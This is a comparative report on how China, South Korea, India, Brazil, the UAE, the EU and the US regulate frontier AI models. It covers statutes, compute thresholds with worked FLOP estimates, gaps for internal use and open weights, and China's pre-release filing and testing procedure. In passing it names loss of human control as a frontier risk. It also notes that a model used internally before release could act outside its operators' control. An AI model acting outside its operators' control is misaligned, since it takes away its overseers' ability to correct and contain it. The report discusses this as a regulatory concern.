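# How China, South Korea, India, Brazil and the UAE regulate frontier AI, compared with the EU and the United States

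## The five countries' rules and the two Western models

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, administrative rules and official guidance that governments apply to companies building the most capable AI models. The two best-known approaches are those of the European Union, which has one binding statute, the AI Act, and the United States, which combines state laws with voluntary federal arrangements. China, South Korea, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are writing their own rules. Some of these already bind companies, while others are still bills or are voluntary guidelines and charters.

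### Terms, and the reasons for regulating the supplier

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level keeps rising, lawmakers who need a fixed threshold often use a proxy such as training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Frontier risk means severe, large-scale harm that such a model could cause or enable: serious cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. Much of what AI laws cover, such as copyright, deepfakes and biased hiring software, falls outside that definition, so a country can have strict AI rules but very few that address frontier risk.

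A supply-side instrument is a rule or condition that applies to those who develop, provide or sell AI, not to those who use it. It can be a statute, a clause in a government purchasing contract or an export control. The supply side includes developers, who build models, and deployers, who offer products or services that run on them. The same company is often both.

Governments have several reasons to start by regulating developers. Only a small number of companies can train a frontier model, while hundreds of millions of people may use one, so a regulator with a few dozen staff might be able to supervise the companies but not the users. The developer also chooses the training data, runs the tests, sets the safeguards and holds the weights, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. A deployer who rents the model over the internet sees little of this. A duty of care on users also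 wouldn't deter someone who wants to build a weapon, since that person is already willing to break the criminal law.

The argument has limits. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can alter the model and remove its safeguards. The deployer also usually knows far more about where a system will run. *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의* (조, Newspim) describes a related request from the Federation of Korean Industries, a business association. If one company turns another's general office AI into a system that affects human safety, the federation wants the company that changed the purpose to carry the duty to manage the risk. EU law already has a rule of this kind. Another limit is that a government can regulate only the suppliers it can reach. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so India, Brazil and the UAE regulate mainly through access to their markets.

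A pre-deployment test is an assessment of a model or service before its release. A serious incident is an event involving an AI system that is grave enough to trigger a legal duty to report, and each law defines it differently. An AI safety institute is a public or publicly designated body that tests advanced models and develops testing methods, but it usually cannot block a release.

"Non-Western" is a loose label for the five countries, useful only as shorthand for "neither the EU nor the US". South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, and its law borrows from both Western models. Its graded duties and its requirement that larger foreign companies appoint a local representative resemble the EU's. Its compute threshold is the same as the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and its enforcement is deliberately light. The US International Trade Administration's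 *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters, presents the law as flexible and distinct from the more prescriptive EU model. Brazil's bill is closer to the EU model, with risk tiers and a category for models that pose systemic risk.

### China

China has binding measures and standards for AI services but no general AI law. The main measures are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued jointly with six other agencies. They took effect on 15 August 2023. They are departmental rules, which rank below national statutes but still bind companies. Separate rules cover recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). Technical standards supply the detail. Some are mandatory, and others are formally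 only recommended but matter in practice because officials use them in filing. In this procedure, a provider submits a safety assessment to the CAC and must appear on a public list before offering a service to the public. The Cybersecurity Law, a statute, has contained an article on AI since 1 January 2026, but the article sets out general policy and gives developers few specific duties.

China intends to pass a comprehensive AI law but has not yet done so. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), published in July, opened with a note that China planned to speed up AI legislation. On 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified an agreement on establishing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes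 law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no general AI law among the measures. A month later the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) still reported that China had no dedicated national AI law.

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued its first comprehensive guidance on disputes involving AI. According to Greenberg Traurig, the guidance covers how courts should apply existing statutes but is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. Liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise, and judges should weigh the scale of the risk and the preventive measures that were technically feasible. A developer with documented safeguards would therefore have a stronger defence in court, whether or not the CAC requires those safeguards.

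In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on AI, which are not yet binding. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. The ministry justified the controls partly by the danger that malicious groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, and partly by the need to keep AI under human control, both of which are frontier risks in the sense used here. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. This leaves a large gap in protection against misuse, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

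### South Korea

South Korea has a general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. An Enforcement Decree, in effect since the same day as the Act, sets out the criteria for applying it. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) oversees both and is deferring most investigations and fines for an initial period.

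The Act promotes the industry as much as it regulates it. Its chapter on developing technology and fostering industry has 17 articles, and its chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). In the ethics chapter, Article 32 is aimed at frontier models. It sets the safety duty for what English texts usually call high-performance AI and the International Trade Administration calls large-scale advanced AI. Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, a separate category for AI in sensitive fields such as health care, hiring and lending. A system can belong to either category, both or neither. Article 12 provides for an AI safety institute.

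Parliament amended the Act twice before it took effect on 22 January 2026, the second time by a law promulgated two days earlier. Work on further changes began at the end of March, when MSIT set up a study group of about 50 people with separate divisions for academics and legal specialists, industry, and civil society. In September a smaller working group, run day to day by the National Information Society Agency, a public body, began turning the study group's discussions into draft articles. 이 (2026) reports in the ZDNet Korea article *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that the ministry planned to pursue changes in the fourth quarter of 2026, after consulting other agencies. Where the divisions disagree sharply, the drafters were considering proposing alternative versions of an article instead of a single text. Their agenda includes AI agents, physical AI (robots and other AI-controlled machines),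 and bills introduced by members of parliament.

In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, the inews24 reporter 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors say the present law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate safety regime for dangerous models. That understates the existing law, since Article 32 already places a safety duty on the largest systems, but a power to designate a particular model would be new. Business wants different changes. According to 조, the 19 requests that the Federation of Korean Industries sent MSIT in October included clearer limits on which systems the Act covers and more concrete rules for high-performance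 and high-impact AI.

On 6 November 2026 the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy adopted a framework for sorting these proposals. Ministries are to consider amending the Basic Act or an existing sectoral law before they propose a new statute, and to act at once only where a risk to life, health or basic rights is confirmed and the law has a clear gap. Defence and national security will get separate legislation because the Basic Act does not cover them. The framework responds to a rise in AI bills. OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (2026) reports that members of the current parliament had introduced 477 bills that mention AI by 19 October, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term. Only 15 of the 477 fell into the council's category of AI safety and trust.

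### India

India has no AI statute. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the voluntary India AI Governance Guidelines. They rest on the judgement that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing statutes can deal with most harms. Those statutes, which are binding, are the Information Technology Act of 2000, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, and general criminal and consumer law. The ministry can also tighten the rules under the Information Technology Act without returning to parliament, as it did in February 2026 for AI-generated media. The guidelines propose a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise it, and a technical role for the national AI safety institute, but they do not create an AI regulator. For a frontier developer, the practical difficulty is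 that the binding statutes cover data, online content and conduct after the fact, but not a model's dangerous capabilities as such. Only the voluntary guidelines discuss AI risk in general.

### Brazil

Brazil has a detailed bill that is not yet law. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, and the Senate approved it in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it on 17 March 2025 and created a special committee to examine it. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro has been the rapporteur, who drafts the committee's opinion, since 20 May 2025. As of 5 November 2026, he had not yet delivered his opinion and no vote was scheduled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The article was produced by the paper's automated newsroom, but it cites the Chamber's own record of the bill's progress, checked that day.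 About 40 related bills are now attached to PL 2338/2023, the most recent since September.

After the committee, the full Chamber must vote on the bill. Because the bill began in the Senate, any amendment would send it back there under Article 65 of the constitution. Most provisions would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if the bill passed unamended early in 2027, it would not apply in full until 2029. The Rio Times adds that it is unsettled whether the bill would apply to developers in the United States, where much frontier AI is developed.

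At a conference in Brasília on 11 November, Ribeiro called regulation the great challenge and said that lawmakers still lack settled models to follow (Correio Braziliense, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, 2026). He wants flexible mechanisms that allow frequent updating, because ordinary legislation cannot keep pace. He also said that leaders of large AI companies fear losing control over their systems. His remarks did not advance the bill, but if he writes those preferences into his opinion, the text will differ from the Senate's version and will have to go back to the Senate.

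The federal government's companion bill, PL 6237/2025, reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025 and would set up the supervisory system that PL 2338/2023 relies on. Under the constitution, only the president can propose laws creating federal executive bodies, which is probably why a senator's bill needed this supplement. According to the *Brazil* entry on the bill in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence would set guidelines, advise the president and coordinate with other authorities. The data protection authority, ANPD, would be responsible wherever no sectoral agency is, and could issue binding rules. The system would also include a committee of experts and a committee of civil society representatives. In its statement of reasons, the government acknowledges that Congress is already examining PL 2338/2023 and argues that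 the executive must be ready for whichever model Congress adopts. Until one of these bills passes, no Brazilian body has a general mandate to supervise frontier models, though general data protection, consumer and copyright law applies to their developers.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has no general AI law, but older and narrower binding rules apply. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*, a legal commentary based on official announcements, lists a federal data protection law in effect since January 2022, federal cybercrime legislation, and sector requirements from the central bank, the securities regulator and the health authorities. The two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have separate data protection regimes. The government has not formally issued the implementing regulations for the federal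 data law, and enforcement remains uncertain. The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence calls for safety, transparency and human oversight but is not binding. The national AI strategy promotes adoption and growth, and it sets goals for government without creating duties for developers.

The UAE's most specific AI rule comes from a free zone, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). Regulation 10 of the DIFC's data protection regulations governs the processing of personal data through autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In November 2026 a DIFC advisory committee proposed an AI Adequacy Protocol that would add risk tiers and certification, but it is only out for comment. Akin's *DIFC Proposes AI Adequacy Protocol Shaping AI Governance And Opens Stakeholder Survey* (2026) reports that the protocol would also map foreign credentials, such as the EU's CE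 marking, against local requirements. Both texts cover a system only if it handles personal data within the zone, even if it could help someone attack a power grid.

On 14 June 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, approved a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports to the Cabinet. It merges the federal AI office, the data office and the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) emphasises digital government and simpler public services. Mondaq likewise reads the mandate as directed mainly at federal bodies, and warns against assuming that the Authority already has enforcement powers over private companies. The Authority may acquire such powers, but for now it could most plausibly influence developers by setting standards for what the government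 buys.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in all member states without national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the chapter since 2 August 2026. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. Brazil's Senate text has a similar disclosure rule for protected works and also requires payment for them. Providers of systemic-risk models, the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models, must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Providers can show compliance through a voluntary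 code of practice from July 2025, but the duties apply whether or not they sign it. Among the seven jurisdictions, only the EU and South Korea have a general AI statute in force at the national or supranational level with a separate tier for the most capable models, and only the EU's supervisor can already use its powers in the ordinary way.

### The United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, and the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026, and the state attorney general enforces it. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, overseen by an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Federal policy has come largely from the executive branch and relies on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 directed officials to develop a voluntary framework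 with frontier developers. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, opposes state AI laws, and a Justice Department task force exists to challenge them in court. The federal testing body, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the body's mission has changed.

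The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for federal AI legislation more than they changed existing law. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate as of 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) considers it far less likely now that Congress will override state AI laws, because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may add to. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable federal safety standards. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to have risk frameworks.

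Such a law would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, can veto those that pass. The election does not rescind the executive orders, none of which needed new legislation, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). The states may well act first, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

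The table sets the seven frameworks side by side, as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal force | Date | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services, with related measures and standards | Measures binding; standards partly mandatory; no general AI law | In force since 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China |
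| South Korea | AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree | Binding; amendments in preparation | In force since 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| India | India AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary; no AI statute | November 2025 | No AI regulator; the electronics and IT ministry leads |
| Brazil | PL 2338/2023 and companion bill PL 6237/2025 | Proposed only | Senate approval December 2024; companion bill December 2025 | None yet; ANPD as residual regulator under the companion bill |
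| UAE | AI Charter and national strategy; data, cybercrime and sector rules | Charter and strategy non-binding; the other rules bind within their fields | Data law in effect since January 2022; new Authority approved June 2026 | AI and Data Authority, mainly for federal bodies; sector and free-zone regulators |
| EU | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Binding | Applicable since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |
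| United States | California and New York frontier laws; federal executive orders | State laws binding once in effect; federal frontier framework voluntary | California 1 January 2026; New York 1 January 2027; federal order June 2026 | State authorities; CAISSI for federal testing and standards |

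## Deciding whether a model is covered

A developer can start by calculating a model's training compute, which the EU, California, New York and South Korea all use to decide which models their laws cover. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also consider the developer's revenue. In South Korea, 10^26 FLOP is one of three conditions that must all be met. Model size is not a criterion in China's main test, Brazil's bill, or the laws that bind developers in India and the UAE.

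### The EU, California and New York

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

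California's law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training one is a frontier developer and has some duties. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York amended its RAISE Act in early 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, including both thresholds. The state has already begun registering the companies that the Act will cover from January, ZDNet Korea reported in November. Under the revenue test, a small company that trains a very large model avoids most of the burden, although its model could be just as dangerous as a large company's.

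A common approximation shows where a model stands:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation should use the number of active parameters, which can be far smaller than the total.

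Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU line but less than a fifth of the South Korean and American line. With 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, the result is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over both. The 100-billion-parameter model crosses the EU line after about 17 trillion tokens and would need about 167 trillion to reach South Korea's.

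### South Korea's three conditions

Article 24 of South Korea's Enforcement Decree sets three conditions for coverage. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing from a Seoul law firm, lists them as cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, the use of cutting-edge AI technology, and a likelihood of widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. ZDNet Korea adds life and physical safety to the third condition and confirms that a system must meet all three conditions. The developer of a system that meets them must give the ministry the results of its safety work. Some English-language guides, including Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), give the threshold in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but the decree counts the total operations used in training.

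The first draft seems to have been broader. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the September 2025 drafts as covering systems trained above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". On that reading, officials could have designated a model trained with less compute. The decree in force does not let them do this, however dangerous the model is.

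The second and third conditions are not numerical. What counts as "cutting-edge" changes over time, so a model that crosses 10^26 some years from now, when many others have done so, may no longer qualify. This has the advantage of keeping ordinary products outside the law. The third condition is harder to apply. A risk assessment is supposed to find out whether a model could cause broad and serious harm, but the duty to carry one out begins only once the answer is yes. A developer that has tested little can therefore sincerely believe that its model falls outside the law.

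At a briefing in January 2026, two days before the Act took effect, Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at MSIT, said that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the standard. ZDNet Korea reports that he described the safety duty as a precaution against much more powerful future systems. It also reports that, after the Act took effect, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung wrote on social media that there was as yet no "superintelligent" AI with cumulative compute of around 10^26, and that even the leading global developers had not reached that level.

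Ryu's claim is hard to defend. Epoch AI, a research group that works from public information, estimates that training Grok 3 and Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took several times 10^26 FLOP each. These estimates could be wrong, but they are well above the compute threshold. Kim's statement could still be true, since a model over the threshold may fail one of the other conditions. But it is hard to see which condition a model would fail if it was among the best in the world when it was released.

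The ministry does not appear to have publicly revised its answer, but its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now describes the technology very differently. In July, he said of frontier models, "They're almost like nuclear weapons", according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026). If he was describing existing models, at least some of them should satisfy the third condition.

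### How to count the compute

MSIT's draft guidelines offered three ways to measure cumulative compute, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. A theoretical estimate uses the model's design and the amount of data, as the formula above does. An empirical or statistical estimate presumably infers the total from measured samples or comparable training runs. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the rate at which they did useful work. The guidelines are not binding, but a developer near the threshold will want a method that officials recognise.

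The hardware method also indicates that, for now, South Korea's safety duty applies in practice to foreign developers. Bae said in July that domestic developers receive support equivalent to roughly 500 to 735 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for training. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a round figure for a recent data-centre GPU, 735 of them would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just over five months but would need more than four years to reach South Korea's 10^26. A Korean company could get there sooner by adding chips of its own. Bae estimated that a model comparable to Mythos, from the American developer Anthropic, would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, at a hardware cost of some 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). Even at the 10^15 rate assumed for the older GPUs, that many chips would reach 10^26 in under four months.

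Reinforcement learning complicates the count. In this stage of training, the model generates many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing but does not itself change the model. Initial training of a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer then has the model generate 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains it on one trillion of them, that training adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.84 × 10^25, just under the Korean threshold. Generating the attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, takes another 4 × 10^24. If that counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 and the model meets the first condition.

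The EU and California have partly settled such questions. Under a recital of the AI Act, cumulative compute covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. This suggests that the attempts count. California's definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but leaves unclear whether synthetic data generation counts.

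Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a bigger problem. Training a student model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generated all of that text, that took another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 9.2 × 10^24 is still below every threshold, although the student may have acquired much of what made its teacher worth regulating. The student would exceed a threshold only if the regulator also counted the compute used to train the teacher. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

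In South Korea, responsibility can pass to a company that substantially changes a covered model, according to Andrew Eichen's article on the Basic Act for the privacy association IAPP. His examples are retraining at least a third of the parameters (the article says "retaining", apparently a misprint), fine-tuning that alters the model's scope or risks, changing its architecture, building it into a high-impact system, and deploying it in a setting that widens its use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A method that adjusts every parameter slightly, with little compute, could therefore exceed the Korean fraction while staying far below the European one.

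### Tests that do not depend on compute

China's Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 imposes a filing duty on services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Earlier Chinese rules on online services apply the same phrase to forums, chat rooms, short-video platforms, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can mobilise people to act. A chatbot open to everyone easily fits this description. The provider of a small model behind a popular app has to file, while a company that sells a much larger model only to factories for process control probably does not. The test suits the regulator's concern with what people read and share, but it is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

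Brazil's Senate added the systemic-risk category to the country's AI bill before passing it. The 2023 text, which AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) reproduces in English, sorts systems by use. It lists high-risk purposes such as credit scoring, recruitment and medical diagnosis, and requires providers of general-purpose systems only to include the intended purposes in a preliminary assessment. The version the Senate passed defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose or generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. A developer of such a system would have to assess in advance whether it poses that risk. The definition contains no compute figure, so two developers with similar models could reach different conclusions. It is also hard to classify some harms, such as the theft of a model's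 weights, as effects on fundamental rights.

Even that definition may not last. Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur, said in May that he would remove the passages that classify systems by risk and leave that task to regulators. He argued that a technology may be high-risk when it first appears but no longer so once people have tested and controlled it. Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas* does not say whether the systemic-risk category would go too. A rival bill, PL 762/2026, would regulate fewer systems. Diniz and Redondo (2026), in *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO*, describe it as concentrating on sectors where an error takes lives or deprives people of rights or essential services. Under such a law, the developer of a general-purpose model might have no duties until someone used the model in one of those sectors.

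Neither India nor the UAE imposes duties based on a model's size or capability. India's data protection law applies to companies that process digital personal data in India, or that process it abroad to offer goods or services to people in India. The rules under the Information Technology Act apply to companies that act as online intermediaries, with extra duties for social media platforms with more than five million registered users. The UAE's federal data law also applies to companies abroad that process the data of people in the UAE. A frontier developer with a consumer chatbot will probably fall under these laws in both countries, but so would a far less capable service that handled the same data.

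### Internal use, open weights and foreign providers

The table compares the main regimes with a model or service test already in force.

| Jurisdiction | Internal use and research | Published weights | Foreign providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Research and testing before market release fall outside the Act | Relief from some documentation duties, but none for systemic-risk models | Covered if they place a model on the EU market; most must appoint a representative |
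| California | Starting to train a frontier model is enough; large developers must assess risks from internal use | No exemption | No representative required |
| South Korea | Internal experiments and testing excluded for deployers; a developer is someone who "develops and provides" AI | No general exemption | Covered if they affect users or the market in Korea; larger ones need a representative |
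| China | Excluded if there is no service to the public in China | Publishing weights is not in itself a public service | Covered if they serve the public in China; the regulator can have the service blocked |

Internal use is the most serious gap for frontier risk. A developer may run its most capable model for months before release, during which someone could steal the weights or the model could act outside its operators' control. China's measures plainly exempt such a model. South Korea's position is less clear. Eichen reports the exclusion for internal experiments and testing in his account of companies that use AI to provide services, and Shin & Kim describe another, for AI used solely within the business, that covers only notice and labelling. Neither exclusion is written for the Article 32 safety duty, but a company that has not yet provided its model to anyone can argue that it is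 not a developer under the Act. Only California clearly regulates the period before release. The EU and South Korea also exclude military and security uses.

In China, whoever runs a public service on an open-weight model has to file, while the company that published the model may not need to. This is convenient for China's many open-weight developers, but it leaves nobody responsible under the measures when a user downloads a model and runs it privately. California's law avoids this gap because it treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment. Brazil's original bill similarly defined providers to include those who supply a system free of charge.

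South Korea reaches foreign companies through the effects of their systems. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to AI from outside the country if it affects users or markets inside it. A foreign company without an address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of these criteria:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $681 million at Cooley's exchange rate) in the previous year;
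- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of more than one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

Shin & Kim add that a previous fine for violating a corrective order is also a ground for requiring a representative. The representative submits the safety results for a covered model and, where necessary, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI. None of the criteria for requiring a representative refers to compute. A foreign laboratory with a covered model but little revenue and few Korean users would therefore owe the safety duty without needing a representative in Korea. A large software company might need one even if it had never trained a frontier model.

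The EU requires any provider from outside the EU, whatever its size, to appoint an authorised representative before placing a general-purpose model on the market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. China's Interim Measures contain no equivalent requirement, and China relies instead on its ability to block foreign services.

### The case for and against compute thresholds

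Compute is the only measure that a developer can estimate before training starts. Capability tests come later, when the model already exists and someone could steal it, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold tends to select companies that can afford to comply, and other companies can tell that they are exempt. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who made the case for such thresholds in 2024, proposed compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

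Critics object that compute thresholds can miss capable or dangerous models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months as developers find more efficient methods. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, far below South Korea's threshold and barely above the EU's. Performance also depends increasingly on how long a model works on each problem after release, which training compute doesn't measure. And a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a small fraction of either threshold. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds as governments were then using them were short-sighted and likely to fail.

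A low threshold can cover too many models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, and many of those are no longer near the frontier. The EU and South Korea can both raise their thresholds without new primary legislation, the EU through a delegated act of the Commission and South Korea through a government amendment to its decree. But a higher threshold excludes more of the efficient models that critics worry about.

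How much these objections matter depends on the legal effect of crossing the compute threshold. In the EU, crossing it creates a presumption that the provider can rebut, and the Commission can also designate models below it. South Korea's two extra conditions exclude large but harmless models, but no provision covers a small model that is dangerous. Lee reports that critics of the Basic Act want its rules to depend more on risk and performance, and that the country's human rights commission expects the decree's lack of clarity to leave loopholes. The extra conditions are vaguer than the compute threshold and have resolved neither concern.

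Kim Sung-won's proposed power to designate high-risk models would let South Korea regulate a small but dangerous model. The bill's sponsors are mainly concerned about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, 안 reports. But to designate a model, officials need access to it and the skill to judge it, and a developer cannot know in advance whether officials will choose its model. The EU reduces that uncertainty by listing its criteria in an annex to the Act. Brazil would face the same problem if Ribeiro leaves risk classification to regulators, because developers would have no numerical threshold or list of criteria to check their models against until the regulators wrote their criteria.

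## Passing China's test and filing before release

To get a filing number from the CAC, China's internet regulator, a company must test its model against a national standard, submit the results and give officials accounts so they can test it themselves. None of the other six jurisdictions requires a general-purpose model to pass an official test before release.

### The legal duty

Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires covered providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. A company that offers its model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, still counts as a provider.

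The article sets no pass mark and no deadline for the regulator, and it does not explicitly require providers to file before launch. For the filing procedure, it refers to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider ten working days to file after it starts a service. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that in practice the CAC built a stricter procedure for generative AI, with testing before release. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. One of them said that practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

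Many providers therefore file twice. The older algorithm filing requires a signed undertaking, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and a description for publication. Bit Wise's sources regarded it as largely a formality. The newer filing, which Chinese lawyers call the large-model filing, is much harder because officials test the model.

### From self-assessment to filing number

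The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide for companies in the southern Chinese city, divides the large-model filing into six steps.

1. The provider notifies the cyberspace office of its province and obtains the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents according to the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses the model in-house, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
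4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model's safety. If it is not satisfied, the provider corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC.
6. The CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. It then either issues a filing number or sends the provider back to start again.

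The documents include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The provider must also supply test accounts, some with its content filters on and some with them off. Officials can then tell whether the model itself gives an acceptable answer or a filter blocks a bad one.

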